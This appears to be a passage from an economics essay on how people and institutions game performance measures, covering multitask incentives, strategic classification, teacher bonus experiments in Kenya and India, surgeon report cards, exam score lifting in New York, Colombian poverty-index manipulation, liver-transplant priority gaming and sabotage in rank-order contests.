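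Gibbons also warns against choosing a measure because it correlates with the target. A division's accounting earnings and the company's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. Paying managers for earnings would still encourage them to neglect long-term work, which affects the share price but not this year's earnings. This is Goodhart's original point. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* turns it into a method by comparing the association between a measure and an organisation's true goal before and after the measure is introduced, and treating a change as evidence of distortion.

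Sears, the American retailer, paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992 as California officials prepared to close its repair business. But Gibbons also mentions a company that installs car windscreens, where almost everything about the job is measured and output rose after a switch from salaries to payment per windscreen.

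### Protecting the unmeasured work

As an alternative to a weaker bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose splitting jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. One teacher could then earn a bonus for basic skills while a colleague on a fixed salary teaches reasoning. This works only if the tasks can be separated. It would be hard, for example, to teach somebody to write well without also teaching them to spell.

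An employer can also forbid competing activities. It can safely let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during working hours, because the commission gives them a reason to return to selling. An office worker on a fixed wage lacks that incentive, so the model predicts stricter rules for office workers.

Fast-food chains let franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales, but they typically pay managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because franchisees own the restaurant's long-term value and lose money if they run it down for quick sales.

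Chaigneau (2026) adds, in *Misaligned Agents*, that a firm can hire managers who already care about what it measures badly, and then reward them strongly for what it measures well. This would explain why companies with environmental and social commitments often tie little pay to those commitments but hire chief executives who believe in them. The firm has to recognise such managers, which is hard because every candidate has a reason to claim these beliefs.

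Finally, the employer can pay for a better measure. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, consider both replacing a distorted measure and adding a second one. In the teaching example, suppose inspectors produce a rating that rises by 1 for each unit of good teaching and ignores drilling. A weight of 1/3 on the test and 8/3 on the rating then rewards good teaching at 3 and drilling at 1, which match their values for learning. This removes the distortion only because teachers in this example cannot game the inspection.

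### Hidden actions and visible features

Often every available measure can be gamed. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) works out which kinds of effort a rule can still encourage.

In their model, a student has a fixed budget of effort, say ten hours, and divides it between studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers from the internet. The teacher can't see how the student divides it.

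The teacher sees only features, in this case a test score and a homework score. Each hour spent on an action adds a known amount to one or more features. Later hours may add less than earlier ones, but effort never lowers a feature.

A rule then turns the features into a grade, and the student divides their hours to get the highest grade possible. Kleinberg and Raghavan require the rule to be *monotone*, meaning that doing better on every feature never lowers the grade, and that the student can always improve the grade by raising some feature. A *linear* rule, a simple special case, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

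They prove that if any monotone rule makes a particular division of effort the student's best choice, some linear rule does too. So if a teacher can't get students to study by changing the percentages for the test and the homework, a more elaborate monotone formula won't work either. An efficient algorithm finds suitable weights or shows that none exist.

### Two grades for one course

Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of study adds 2 points to each. Study is the slower way to raise either score by itself. But if the test and the homework each count for half the grade, an hour of study adds 1 + 1 = 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. The student gets the highest grade by studying for all ten hours.

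If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 points and an hour of study adds 2, so the student cheats. If the test has weight w, an hour of study still adds 2 points, while an hour of cheating adds 3w and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − w). Study is therefore the best choice when w is between one third and two thirds.

Now suppose the material is harder, so an hour of study adds only 1 point to each score. Study adds 1 point to the grade whatever the weights are. Cheating and copying still add 3w and 3(1 − w). These two sum to 3, so at least one is 1.5 or more, and no weighting makes study the best choice.

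A cleverer formula doesn't help, because cheating and copying raise the scores faster than studying does. An hour of study adds 1 point to each score. Twenty minutes of cheating and twenty minutes of copying add the same, and leave twenty minutes to raise both scores further. As long as higher scores never lower the grade, no formula can give the student who studied a better grade than the one who cheated and copied. For example, if the teacher bases the grade on the lower of the two scores, an hour of study adds 1 point, but half an hour each of cheating and copying adds 1.5.

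Replacing study with cheating and copying saves time only if an hour of study adds less than 1.5 points to each score. At 1.5 points, the replacement takes exactly an hour. If an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, matching it takes forty minutes of cheating and forty of copying.

This also explains why linear rules are enough. Finding the fastest replacement for an hour of study is an optimisation problem. Its dual, in linear programming terms, is the problem of finding weights under which no action earns more per hour than study. The two problems have the same answer, so suitable weights exist whenever every replacement takes at least an hour. If effort has diminishing returns, how quickly they diminish affects which weights work, but not whether any exist.

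Studying can be the better choice because it raises both scores at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan see the same possibility for a review platform that ranks restaurants by their ratings and their number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews to raise the first or pay people to check in to raise the second, but better food raises both. This is a reason to combine measures that have to be gamed in different ways. A second measure that the same trick raises would not help much.

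A designer may be able to encourage either of two kinds of effort but not both at once. Suppose an hour of writing practice adds 3 points to an essay score, an hour of exercises adds 3 points to a maths score, and an hour at a cramming school adds 2 points to both. A teacher can encourage writing by counting only the essay, or exercises by counting only the maths test. But no rule makes a student do both, because 45 minutes of cramming raises both scores as much as an hour split evenly between writing and exercises. With many actions, finding the largest set that a rule can encourage together is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

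### When students differ or come back next term

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that all students have the same abilities, that the teacher knows what an hour of each action achieves, and that students calculate perfectly. The first assumption matters for the theorem because nonlinear rules can do better than linear ones when people differ in what their effort achieves. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) describe this result by Alon and colleagues in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*.

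A change to the classroom example shows how. Study still adds 2 points an hour to each score. Anna can instead add 5 points an hour to her test score by cheating, or 2.5 to her other score by copying, and Ben's gains are the reverse. Anna studies only if the test counts for between 20 and 40 percent of the grade, and Ben only if it counts for between 60 and 80 percent, so no single weighting makes both study. But if the grade is the lower of the two scores, both study, because studying raises it by 2 points an hour and the best mixture of cheating and copying raises it by only about 1.7.

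Ahmadi and colleagues also describe work by Harris and colleagues on a version with several rounds, in which real improvement carries over to later rounds and gaming does not. This lets the designer encourage more kinds of effort. In the classroom where an hour of study adds only 1 point to each score, suppose the student remembers the material and gains the same points again next term. With equal weights, study earns 2 points over the two terms, against 1.5 for cheating. A student who leaves after one term does not benefit from the carryover.

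### Teacher prizes in Kenya

In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2003) tested rewards for teachers in 100 rural primary schools in western Kenya. The researchers chose the 50 odd-numbered schools on a list ordered by earlier aid, area and alphabet. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes at these schools for either the highest scores or the greatest improvement in the government's district exams. All teachers of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school received the same prize, worth between 21 and 43 percent of a typical month's salary. There were prizes for 24 of the 50 schools.

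The charity tried to block some obvious tricks. It gave pupils who missed a multiple-choice exam a score of 15, lower than the 25 or so they would have got by guessing. It counted only pupils already at the school in February 1998, so schools gained nothing by recruiting strong pupils later.

Scores rose on at least some of the exams that determined the prizes, but the researchers found little sign of better teaching. Teachers were still absent about 20 percent of the time. Their teaching methods and the amount of homework they set did not change either, although 75 percent of the teachers interviewed in programme schools said that homework had increased. The number of exam preparation sessions outside normal lessons did increase. Kremer, Glewwe and Ilias's *Teacher Incentives*, another summary of the trial, adds that scores did not rise on exams unrelated to the prizes. After the programme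 ended, its pupils no longer did better than those in the other schools.

Data from 1998 suggest why teachers chose extra coaching sessions. Pupils scored 0.044 standard deviations higher when their teacher coached in one more term or school holiday. They scored only 0.0115 standard deviations higher when their teacher came to school 20 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. Keener teachers may differ in other ways, but if these correlations are causal, Glewwe and colleagues estimate that a day of coaching raised scores at least ten times as much as a day of ordinary attendance.

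### Teacher bonuses in India

For *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Muralidharan and Sundararaman ran a larger experiment in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. They randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses for individual teachers, 100 to bonuses shared equally by a school's teachers, and 100 to no bonus. In the first year, the bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average maths and language scores after the first five. A teacher whose pupils improved by 12 points would receive 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's salary.

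The formula counted every pupil's improvement, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark. In the first year, a pupil who skipped the final test counted as having made no progress, and in the second year as having fallen by 5 points. Teams from outside the school gave the tests, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers at a central location on the same day.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than those in schools without bonuses. The average gain of 0.22 would move a median pupil past about 9 percent of the others. Individual bonuses produced a gain of 0.28 and shared ones 0.15, though this difference is only weakly significant. Pupils in schools that instead received an extra teacher or a grant for materials gained less than 0.1, and the bonuses cost about a quarter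 less than that extra support.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman also tested science and social studies, which earned no bonus. Pupils in the bonus schools did significantly better in both, though their scores should have fallen if teachers had taken time from these subjects to teach maths and language. As in Kenya, teachers came to school no more often, but observation and interviews suggested that those present taught more and put in more effort.

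### Why the results differ

Muralidharan and Sundararaman explain their result with a version of Baker's model. They argue that bonuses are more likely to help where teachers do little to begin with, because there is less good teaching to displace. In India, a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching. Bonuses are also safer where preparing for exams is not much worse for learning than ordinary lessons, which may be true in India.

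This may explain why the bonuses did no visible harm in India, but it can't explain the contrast with Kenya, where teachers were also often absent. Glewwe and colleagues also thought Kenya was a favourable place for such a programme because most teaching there was already by rote.

The exams are a more likely explanation. Kenya used government exams, most of them multiple-choice, and teachers commonly prepared pupils with old papers. In India, a testing company wrote new tests, about 30 percent of which required pupils to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar way. In any year, at most 18 percent of the questions had appeared before in any grade at the same school. Drilling therefore probably added fewer points in India, so scores tracked learning more closely.

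How long teachers expected the programmes to last may also have mattered. The Kenyan charity first announced a one-year programme and extended it later, so teachers had little reason to care what pupils would remember afterwards. The Indian teachers heard that their programme would probably continue. From the second year, they earned a bonus only for gains above the previous year's level, so if pupils crammed and then forgot, their teacher would have to make up the lost ground before earning anything.

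The size of the reward group differed too. Kenyan teachers shared a prize with about half a dozen colleagues and had to beat other schools to win it. An Indian school had about three teachers, and the bonus depended only on its own pupils' results. But even the shared bonuses in India raised scores, so sharing alone can't explain the difference.

Part of the contrast may come from when the researchers measured scores. The Indian results were measured while the bonuses were still running, whereas one of the main findings from Kenya is that the gains disappeared after the programme ended. Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that the effects of almost all education programmes fade once they stop. Fading scores are therefore weaker evidence of gaming, but the usual fading doesn't explain why Kenyan pupils didn't improve on unrelated exams, some of which they took during the programme.

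The gains in science and social studies are strong evidence that teachers did not neglect unrewarded subjects, but weaker evidence of deeper learning, because better reading or more practice at taking tests could raise scores in every subject. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also cite experiments in New York and Tennessee in which paying teachers for performance had no effect on learning.

The two experiments differed in their exams, duration and reward formulas, so they can't show how much each difference mattered. Separating these effects would require a trial that offers all teachers the same bonus, gives some schools predictable exams and others unfamiliar ones, and tests every pupil again a year after the bonuses end.

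## Moving cases across a boundary: who is counted, and who passes

A school can raise its average by keeping weak pupils away from the exam, so the bonus schemes in Kenya and India both penalised absence. A school can also move weak pupils into a category that the rule doesn't count. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues cite three studies of American schools that tried to change who took the tests once the results had consequences.

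Any organisation judged by an average can do something similar. Suppose a job-training centre has ten applicants. Eight have a 75 percent chance of finding work after the course, and two, who have been unemployed for years, have a 25 percent chance. If the centre accepts everyone, it can expect 65 percent of its trainees to find work. If it turns those two away, it can expect 75 percent without improving its teaching.

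Where a rule has a cut-off between failing and passing, participants can also move cases across it. They may concentrate their help on people just below the cut-off, or alter those people's scores.

### Adjusting for risk

When providers select easy cases, designers usually respond with *risk adjustment*, which compares a provider's results with those an average provider would have achieved with the same people. For surgery, an analyst uses past records to estimate how likely each patient was to die, given factors such as age and diagnoses. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of deaths. The surgeon's score is the actual number divided by the expected number, so a score below 1 is better than average.

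Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients without diabetes, each with a 1 percent risk of dying according to the formula, and 20 with diabetes, each with a 10 percent risk. The expected number of deaths is 1 + 2 = 3. An average surgeon loses three patients, scores 3/3 = 1, and gains nothing by refusing people with diabetes as a group.

But the surgeon has examined the patients and may know about risks that the formula misses because nobody recorded them. Suppose ten of the patients with diabetes have an advanced form and a true risk of 15 percent, and the other ten have a mild form and a risk of 5 percent. If the surgeon refuses the advanced cases, the formula predicts 1 + 1 = 2 deaths, but the true expected number is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The score improves to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 with no change in the surgeon's skill.

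*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two more reasons for surgeons to refuse sick patients, even when they have no information about a patient's risk beyond what the formula includes. A weak surgeon may do almost as well as a good one on healthy patients, and so can hide the difference by avoiding sick ones. Results for sick patients also vary more. The variance is about nine times as large for a patient with a 10 percent risk of death as for one with a 1 percent risk. A few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of the ranking, and the bad publicity probably does more harm than a lucky year does good.

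A hospital can also accept the same patients and describe them differently. If it adds a diabetes diagnosis to the records of ten of the 100 patients, the expected number of deaths rises from 3 to 3.9, and three actual deaths give a score of 0.77. The new diagnoses needn't be false, since some patients may have a mild condition that the hospital would not otherwise have recorded.

Hospitals change what they record when money depends on it. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* lists four studies in which hospitals moved towards better-paid diagnoses after payment rates changed. One, by Dafny, found little evidence that higher payments changed how long patients stayed, how many procedures they had or whether they survived. These studies are about payments, but a ranking's risk formula creates the same temptation. Adding a diagnosis to the formula gives hospitals less reason to turn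 away patients who have it, but more reason to diagnose it in others.

### Heart-surgery report cards

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, both raw and adjusted for risk. In 1992, it added figures for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania began publishing figures for both hospitals and surgeons. Early studies, almost all from New York, credited these report cards with dramatic improvements in care. But in one survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

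The death rate among bypass patients could fall because surgery improved or because the patients were healthier, so Dranove and colleagues also followed people who had just had a heart attack. Surgeons can decline bypass patients because the surgery is usually planned, but a heart attack is an emergency, and the hospital where the patient arrives almost always admits them. Report cards should therefore have little effect on who is in this group, although many of these patients are candidates for a bypass.

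The researchers used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. These covered 1.77 million heart attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients, with some people in both groups. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. It measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before. A surgeon can't alter that figure afterwards, though a hospital can add a diagnosis to a patient's record.

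Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending fell by 7 percent among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and hardly changed in the other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8 to 9 percent in both groups of states. So surgeons in the two report-card states had shifted towards healthier patients. They also performed more bypasses on heart attack patients, but all of the increase was among those who had not been in hospital during the previous year. Sicker patients received less angioplasty, an alternative to bypass that opens a blocked artery with a balloon, even though the report cards didn't cover it. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment of sick patients.

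Sicker heart attack patients did worse as a result. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 9.4 percent among all heart attack patients. The share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, compared with an average of 5.5 percent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but not significantly in another. Healthier patients benefited slightly. Hospital spending rose by about 4 percent, though this was not significant when the researchers compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey.

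When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had received a bypass, they found, as earlier studies had, that deaths within a year appeared to fall, in this case by about one percentage point. The report cards looked successful when the count left out the people whom surgeons had declined.

### When selection improves the match

A patient who is turned away may end up with a better surgeon. Sick patients probably gain most from a skilled surgeon, and report cards could help them find one. The same data contain signs of this. In New York and Pennsylvania, the heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike in how ill they were, and teaching hospitals received sicker ones. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were much healthier than before.

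If teaching hospitals are better, which the study assumes but can't check directly, this sorting is a benefit. But the figures on heart failure and repeat heart attacks already include that benefit, and sicker patients still did worse, so better matching didn't make up for the refusals and delays during the first few years. It might later, as weak surgeons give up bypass surgery and others improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that publication also makes it hard to tell who is choosing whom, because patients and surgeons start selecting each other at the same time.

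Dranove and colleagues propose reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has had an operation. A hospital's figures would then include heart attack patients it declined to operate on. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence of selection there. This is only weak support, because these reports used cruder data and California's took effect only in 1994, so hospitals may have ignored them. Reporting by illness also makes it harder to see how good an individual surgeon is, since many other people treat the same patient.

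### Why scores pile up at a cut-off

Like the engineers just short of being "heavy users" of AI, people just below a pass mark have the most to gain from a few extra points, whether they earn the points or someone falsifies them. How far below the mark falsification is still worthwhile depends on how hard it is to manipulate the score and how large the reward is.

Falsification near a cut-off leaves a pattern that analysts can look for. In a large population, the number of people at each score normally changes gradually, so an analyst can fit a smooth curve to the scores far from the cut-off and use it to estimate how many people should be at each score nearby. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the curve predicts 1,000 exam papers at every mark from 60 to 65, but there are only 600 at each mark from 60 to 64 and 3,000 at 65. There are 2,000 papers missing below the pass mark and 2,000 extra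 at 65, so someone has probably raised 40 percent of the papers that belonged between 60 and 64 to a pass.

The method estimates how many scores somebody changed, but not which ones. It also misses evenly spread generosity, because adding three marks to every paper shifts the whole curve without creating a pile-up. Pile-ups can also have innocent causes, such as pupils retaking an exam until they pass, so Dee and colleagues used only first attempts when they applied the method to New York's school-leaving exams.

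### Teachers who marked their own school's exams

High school students in New York take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. During the years that Dee and colleagues studied, a Regents Diploma required at least 65 in each of five core subjects. A lesser diploma required only 55, but the state was phasing it out. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers, and the state told them to re-mark every maths and science paper that scored between 60 and 64.

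Dee and colleagues studied 1.6 million core exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. They estimated that teachers had lifted about 6 percent of all the exams over a cut-off, and 44 percent of those that could be lifted with a small change.

The shape of the pile-up shows how teachers raised the scores. In maths and science, where a teacher can add a single point for a partly correct answer, nearly all of the extra papers were at exactly 55 or 65. In English, one more point on an essay usually adds four points to the final score, so the extra papers were spread over several marks above the line. One chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions still had a pile-up, but a much smaller one, apparently because changing a student's answer is harder or feels worse than grading an essay generously.

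Correcting honest mistakes can't explain this pattern. If teachers had re-marked papers only to improve accuracy, they would have lowered some scores and raised others, and they would not have stopped as soon as a student passed.

The evidence suggests that the rewards and penalties attached to schools' results were not the main reason teachers lifted scores. Teachers lifted 60 percent of the papers near the line in 2001 and 2002, before the city's schools faced either of the later accountability systems, and 42 percent after both were in place. Schools that had missed their federal targets lifted no more than those that had met them. In an experiment that paid staff partly for Regents results, schools with the bonus lifted 41 percent and schools without it 44 percent. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers were trying to spare their students the consequences of barely failing. Practices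 differed widely between schools and persisted more in subjects where the same teachers stayed.

In February 2011, the Wall Street Journal reported on the pile-up. In May the state banned schools from re-marking papers, and the city then began sending papers to central locations to be marked by teachers from other schools. About half of the city's high schools joined a central-marking pilot in June 2012, and the rest had switched by June 2013. The staggered switch allows a useful comparison, and the table gives the share of papers just below 65 that teachers raised to 65 or above.

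| June exams | Marking | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, re-marking allowed | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | none detected | none detected |

The 0.4 percent is too small to distinguish from zero. The ban on re-marking removed most of the gaming, and central marking removed the rest. But no school marked centrally without the ban, so the data can't show what central marking would have achieved alone.

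Dee and colleagues estimate that having a score lifted over the line raised a student's chance of graduating by 17 percentage points. But it lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 10 points, probably because students who had passed with help never went back to learn the basics. After the reforms, the share of students near the line who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 points, but the share who passed within two years fell by only 11. Many retook the exam, and some scored well above 65. The reforms therefore made the score a better measure of what students knew, but they also kept some students who had been close to dropping out from getting a diploma.

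### A poverty index before and after its formula became known

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty index to decide who could receive social benefits, mainly subsidised health insurance. Interviewers asked households about their circumstances, including housing, utilities, education and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). In towns and cities, families with a score of 47 or less qualified. The national government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software, but municipalities chose when to hold the interviews and processed the answers.

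Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. At first, they found no consistent jump at 47, but they did find bursts of interviews before local elections, especially in 1997. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, so a mayor could win support just by sending interviewers.

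Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 there were suddenly more people just below the cut-off than just above it, and the difference grew until 2003.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most of them matched. Whoever lowered the scores had therefore usually changed the answers, from which the software then calculated a lower score. The researchers also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and found about 415,000 people with suspicious records. Of these, 97 percent had scores below 47, and 91 percent had been interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31, and the same supervisor, coordinator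 and data entry clerk had handled their forms.

Those 45,000 people would not have created a pile-up at the cut-off, because 31 is far below it. Someone who copies a set of answers that works doesn't need to find the smallest sufficient change. Falsified scores cluster just inside the cut-off only when each extra point has a downside for the person falsifying, which is one reason to combine the pile-up test with a search for repeated answers.

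The 1999 recession, which made many Colombians poorer, can't explain a jump at exactly 47. The same formula produced no jump when applied to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which respondents had nothing to gain from a low score. The jump was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews held during the six months before the next election. This suggests that local politicians were involved, although some households and interviewers may have lied as well.

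By a rough calculation, officials and others changed the scores of about three million people, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. The harm depends on who these people were. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that if some of them were truly in need, lowering their scores corrected a mistake in the formula.

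### Pupils near the proficiency line

A cut-off can distort behaviour even if nobody falsifies anything. The No Child Left Behind Act, an American law passed in 2001, judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. Suppose a class has five pupils who will almost certainly fall short, fifteen who will almost certainly pass and ten who could go either way. An extra hour of help can raise the school's figures only if it goes to those ten.

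*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2012) quotes a press report in which a teacher recalled that "we were told to cross off the kids who would never pass". The staff also crossed off pupils who would have passed if tested the next day, and concentrated on the rest.

Neal and Schanzenbach compared the test scores of Chicago pupils before and after the federal law took effect, and before and after a similar local reform in 1996. They found that the gains were concentrated among pupils in the middle. The weakest fifth graders did not score higher in maths or reading, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. They conclude that where officials set the line determines how teachers divide their time between pupils of different abilities.

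The pupils in the middle may have learnt more, so their higher scores could reflect real improvement. The gap is that other pupils are left out. If the law's designers cared only about the number of proficient pupils, the schools did what the designers wanted, but the law's name suggests a broader goal.

This kind of distortion needn't produce a pile-up, because a teacher who gives a pupil extra lessons can't control whether the pupil ends up with 64, 66 or 70. In New York City, exams for younger pupils also had important cut-offs, but the state marked them centrally, and Dee and colleagues found no jump in the scores. That rules out large-scale falsification at the cut-offs but doesn't show which pupils got the most attention.

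### Intensive care and the liver waiting list

Surgeons in the United States performed about 6,000 liver transplants a year in the early 2000s, and more than 2,000 people a year died waiting. Livers were supposed to go to the sickest patients first. Until 2002, patients in intensive care ranked above everyone else on the local list, so a transplant centre could raise a patient's priority by moving them into intensive care.

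Some centres did so for people who did not need intensive care. Newspapers reported that some patients listed as in intensive care at the University of Illinois spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university's transplant programme eventually had to pay a $2 million fine.

A new system replaced this one around 1 March 2002. It ranks patients by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) and no longer considers whether they are in intensive care. The score combines three blood test results into a measure of a patient's risk of dying without a transplant.

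Snyder found that the share of transplant patients who came from intensive care fell from 24 percent in the year before the change to 13 percent in the year after, even though the average patient was slightly sicker by the new score. If centres had used intensive care only for medical reasons, its use should have risen or stayed about the same.

He also compared the 23 areas that had only one transplant centre with the 27 where several centres drew on the same supply of livers. Intensive care could move a patient ahead of another centre's patients only in areas with several centres. The share fell from 27 to 14 percent in those areas, and from 14 to 10 percent in areas with one centre. The average MELD score of intensive care patients also rose from 26 to 31 where there were several centres, so those centres were sending fewer of their healthier patients to intensive care. Snyder cautions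 that the areas may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that competition caused the gaming.

Snyder found no evidence that the gaming sent livers to the wrong people. Transplant recipients in areas with several centres did not become noticeably sicker after the reform, compared with those in areas with only one, as they should have if livers had been misdirected. He argues that each centre moved its own sickest patients up the list, so the centres' efforts largely cancelled out. If two centres each put their three sickest patients in intensive care, all six move up, but they are roughly the six who would have been at the top anyway. The hospitals have wasted expensive beds, but a centre that refused to take part would have put its own patients at a disadvantage.

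### What the repairs left open

Taking the measurement away from the interested party worked best for the Regents exams, where schools could send the papers elsewhere for marking. This is harder with a poverty interview, because somebody has to visit the household. Colombia centralised the questionnaire and the calculation, but the answers were still collected locally, and that is where the falsification happened. Independent auditors could check a sample of those answers, at a cost. Outside marking also leaves the cut-off in place, so teachers still have a reason to concentrate on pupils near it, and a school can still benefit if its weakest pupils stay at home.

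A graded reward removes much of the reason to concentrate on one score. The education research centre C-SAIL recommends judging schools by an index with as many performance categories as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to their level. A school would then get some credit for moving a weak pupil up a category, even if that pupil was still far from proficient. The Indian bonus formula, which counted every pupil's improvement, followed the same principle. Some decisions are harder to grade because they have only two outcomes, such as whether a student graduates or whether a family has insurance.

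Grading also spreads the incentive to cheat over the whole range of scores, so it does little good if the score is easy to alter. Under the old liver system, for example, priority among patients outside intensive care depended partly on a clinical score that included the amount of fluid in the abdomen, which doctors could judge only subjectively without invasive surgery. Snyder reports a widespread belief that most centres gave almost everybody a high rating for fluid, although no data confirm this. The MELD score was more finely graded and was based on blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate. Because the two changes were made together, Snyder's comparison can't show how much each contributed.

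In the second round of interviews, which began in 2003, the Colombian government used a new questionnaire, kept the formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. A household that doesn't know the formula can still guess that it should hide a washing machine. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that documents manipulation by individuals in this round.

Inputs that are hard to alter may also leave out something important. *The MELD System for Liver Allocation* reports that in the first year of the new system, transplants from deceased donors increased and deaths on the waiting list fell slightly. But the three blood tests do not capture every patient's needs. Someone with early liver cancer may need a transplant soon and still have a low score. Centres can therefore request higher priority for such patients, and a regional review board assesses whether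 the request is appropriate. This brings back some of the judgement that the blood tests replaced, but the centre that wants the liver no longer makes the final decision.

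## Competing for position: sabotage, deliberate losing and collusion

The transplant centres that moved patients into intensive care gained little over each other, because their efforts largely cancelled out. This often happens when a reward depends on rank. The number of good places is fixed, so one participant's gain is another's loss, and a participant can gain by harming a rival as well as by improving. Two participants may also collude to take the available places at the expense of a third. Under some rules a lower place is better than a higher one, so participants can benefit from losing deliberately.

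### Prizes for beating a colleague

The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published the standard model of such contests in 1981. Two equally able workers produce output that depends on effort and luck, and the employer pays a high prize to whoever produces more and a low prize to the other. Each worker keeps adding effort until

cost of one more unit of output = (high prize − low prize) × increase in the chance of winning

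Only the difference between the prizes affects effort. The employer needs to know who did better but not by how much. A bad year for the whole market doesn't change who wins, because it hurts both workers equally.

In 1989 Lazear added sabotage to the model of workers competing for prizes. Lowering a colleague's output by one unit improves a worker's chance of winning as much as raising their own by one unit. A larger gap between prizes therefore encourages both, and Lazear concluded that employers should pay people more equally where they can harm each other's work.

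Suppose the difference between the two workers' luck is equally likely to be anything from −20 to 20 units. One more unit of output then raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/40, which is worth $10 if the winner's prize is $400 more than the loser's. If the effort of producing e units costs a worker the equivalent of e²/2 dollars, each produces 10 units. Suppose each can also destroy s units of the other's output at a cost to themselves of s² dollars. Each then destroys 5 units, which leaves their chances of winning even but cuts output per worker from 10 units to 5.

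If a unit is worth $10 to the employer, each worker's remaining output is now worth $50. Effort and sabotage together cost each worker $75, and the employer has to make up that amount in pay. Sabotage therefore lowers the best prize gap from $400 to about $133.

Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm tested the idea in a 2010 experiment in which students prepared letters and envelopes. A prize for the best worker raised effort when the students could not harm each other. When students competing for the prize assessed one another's work, they marked each other down, and the prize no longer raised effort, apparently because they expected unfair marks.

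Sabotage helps the saboteur most when there are few rivals. A finalist who trips the only other finalist has practically won. In a pool of a thousand, an applicant who damages another's application moves up one place at most, but could pass hundreds by improving or by gaming the score.

### Effort that leaves the order unchanged

Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022), in *Strategic ranking*, modelled a competition of this larger kind, in which a school has more applicants than places. The school can't see applicants' skill, and each applicant chooses how much effort to put into a test. The score is skill multiplied by effort. A given amount of effort is equally hard for every applicant, and each additional unit is harder than the last.

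The school chooses the chance of admission at each rank, but must fill its places. It might admit everyone in the top fifth, or hold a lottery among the top two fifths.

In equilibrium, applicants have the same chances of admission as if the school had ranked them by skill alone. If reaching a certain score is worthwhile for one applicant, it is also worthwhile for anyone more skilled, who needs less effort to get there. Applicants above a cut-off still have to make an effort, but only enough that overtaking them isn't worthwhile for those below. Liu and colleagues compare this to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the highest losing bid.

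The table applies the functions from their illustrations to 1,000 applicants for 200 places. Skill is evenly distributed, and the score is twice the applicant's skill rank (from 0 to 1) times the square root of effort. Effort e reduces the applicant's payoff by e² times the value of a place.

| | Admit the top 200 | Draw 200 from the top 400 | Draw 200 from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of those admitted | 1.60 | 1.01 | 0 |
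| Average score of all applicants | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total cost of effort, in places | 130 | 78 | 0 |

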